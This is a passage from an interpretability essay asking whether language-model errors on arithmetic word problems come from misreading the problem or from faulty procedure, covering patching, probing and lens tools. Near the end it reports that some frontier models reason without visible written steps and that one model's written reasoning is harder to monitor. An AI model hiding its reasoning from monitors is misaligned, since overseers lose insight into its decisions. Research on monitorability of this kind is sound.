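Quirke's result seems to conflict with experiments by Cheng's team, who transferred an operation between word problems in Llama-3 8B, one of Quirke's three models. But Cheng's team copied the whole residual stream at the last token, which combines the output of all earlier components, while Quirke copied the output of one to five heads. A model could represent an operation in a transferable form even if no small group of heads contains it.

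The method of transfer may matter too. Quirke also added an average "plus" or "minus" direction to Qwen's residual stream on expressions such as (a ± b) × c. The model never gave the answer for the other operation in 32 attempts each way.

Switching off the heads that Qu and Gomes linked to planning led mostly to planning errors, so these heads have passed a demanding version of the first test. They still need a transfer test, in which a researcher copies their output from a problem that requires a subtraction into one that doesn't and checks whether the model makes exactly that subtraction. A control patch between two problems that need the same operations should have no such effect.

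### Encoded but read out wrongly

A model could also represent the right answer but fail to use it in its reply. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) separates what a model encodes from how it turns this into an answer. The study compares six base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to act as assistants.

In one task, models judged whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six base models, but some of the models answered poorly. Given a random true statement and a random false one, OLMo 2 7B leaned more towards "True" for the true one only about 71% of the time. Apertus 1.5 8B did so about 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, the figures rose to about 99% for OLMo and almost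 100% for Apertus.

The probe's success has a simpler explanation than an expression failure that training repaired. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't match. A probe can detect whether they match and reverse the result, even if the model never takes the "not" into account.

Another of Laubrock's results supports this explanation. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on plain statements mostly got the negated ones backwards, which suggests that the models' main representation of truth ignored the negation. If so, the models may have had no correct judgement to express, and the error is closer to a recognition failure. A probe trained on both plain and negated statements would be a better test, because it would have to combine the match with the negation.

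To find where training had improved the models, Laubrock copied states from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying the states at the statement's own words reproduced 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so the improvement came largely from a change in how the model encodes the statement. Apertus's answers improved similarly, but copying those states reproduced at most 23% of the improvement. Copying the states after the statement reproduced 96% at layer 10, so the improvement in Apertus came largely from later processing.

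A training experiment gives better evidence that readout can change while the encoding stays much the same. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of news articles by people and by AI. When comparing newspaper texts it hadn't seen, the model trained with the labelled examples leaned more towards "AI" for the AI-written text in about 94% of comparisons, against 48% without them. Probe results on the texts' own words changed little. On short chat messages, however, the same training lowered the figure from 51% to 34%. The model had learned to rely on features that mark AI writing in news articles, rather than to express a general judgement it already had.

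### Are recognition and procedure separate at all?

All of these tests depend on the assumption that a model forms a reading of the problem and then uses it in its procedure. But the model could instead solve word problems with something like the "bag of heuristics" reported for arithmetic. "But five of them" might favour subtraction, "smaller" might favour it a little more, and the mention of a harvest might favour addition. The choice of operation would then depend on the balance of these cues, and no internal state would represent the problem as a whole. In that case, it would make little sense to ask whether the model had misread the clause or planned badly.

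Quirke treats recognising a request, selecting a computation and producing an answer as questions to ask about a component, not as successive stages, because one component can contribute at several points. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searches separately for attention heads whose removal makes a model's output resemble Broca's aphasia and for heads whose removal makes it resemble Wernicke's. Across 13 pairs of such sets, excluding ties in the rankings, the Broca's and Wernicke's sets shared 383 heads, compared with 156 expected by chance. A similar overlap between the heads behind misreadings and those behind bad plans would make it harder to describe the two as failures at separate stages.

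But experiments can test whether the stages are separable. If the same mixture of cues produces every error, the probe's sorting shouldn't predict which repair works. For example, the reading repair might correct 45% of the stories in the "don't count" group and 25% of the others, while the planning repair corrects 50% and 30%. Both repairs would then work better on the same group, which would suggest that its stories are easier to correct. This pattern would count against separate stages if it held across many stories and several models. So would a finding that every reading repair strong enough to correct the kiwi problem also disrupts subtraction in unrelated problems.

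A negative result would mean little if the probe were poor or the researcher had chosen the wrong heads. The repairs should therefore also work in cases where the cause is known. In one of Quirke's checks of this kind, adding a known task direction to prompts that left the task open raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%.

For the kiwi problem, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of a model. One would train on stories in which people always throw small fruit away. The other would learn to subtract after "but five of them" while still answering questions about the story correctly. If the results of the two repairs didn't distinguish these copies, they wouldn't show whether an ordinary model fails at recognition or in the procedure. Even in these copies, the source of the failure would be uncertain, because training controls their answers but not how they reach them.

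Cheng's team could transfer an operation between unrelated stories, which is the best evidence so far against a pure mixture of cues. The transfer would be hard to explain if the operation existed only as scattered reactions to the first story's words. But their experiment didn't separate reading a story from choosing an operation.

### What is possible on the strongest models

Outsiders can't run these probes and patches on private models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. They can give such a model the four stories with rules and remarks, ask it separately whether the small kiwis count, or supply the right equation and see whether it calculates 190. A correct result from the supplied equation would make an arithmetic error a less likely explanation for the failure, but none of these tests can show what the model represented when it answered the original problem.

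The written reasoning of the strongest models may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A wrong answer may then have no written step that shows the error.

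AI companies can look inside their own models, but they have moved away from trying to explain them completely. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a full account of how models work. According to Lindsey, it now concentrates more on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. The kiwi test can be run without a complete account because it only checks whether two repairs work on different failures. Lindsey says his team is already doing similar work, investigating what causes unwanted behaviour.

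Some of Anthropic's tools are available for open-weight models, including the one described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description. They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

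Applied just after the clause about small kiwis, such a tool might produce "five kiwis discarded" or "five kiwis slightly small". A researcher could also try a reading repair by editing the description, rebuilding the state from it and patching that state into the model. But the tool is trained to reconstruct the state accurately, not to describe it truthfully, so its descriptions need the same causal checks as a probe.

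Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, offer another tool, the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. In their tests, it identified the intermediate quantities used in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions of the lens did. They describe the work as preliminary and provide code and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

The largest open-weight models are closer to the strongest private ones but harder to study. Agarwal's team applied the logit lens to 51 sign errors by a 675-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that 39 peaked late, but did not run causal tests because they would have required too much computing power. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) intervened in Qwen3-235B, blocking attention between parts of the prompt to learn how meaningless filler tokens help it multiply four-digit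 numbers. No single attention route accounted for the whole benefit. If information about the small kiwis also travels by several routes in such a model, a reading repair at one position could fail even when the model has misread the clause.
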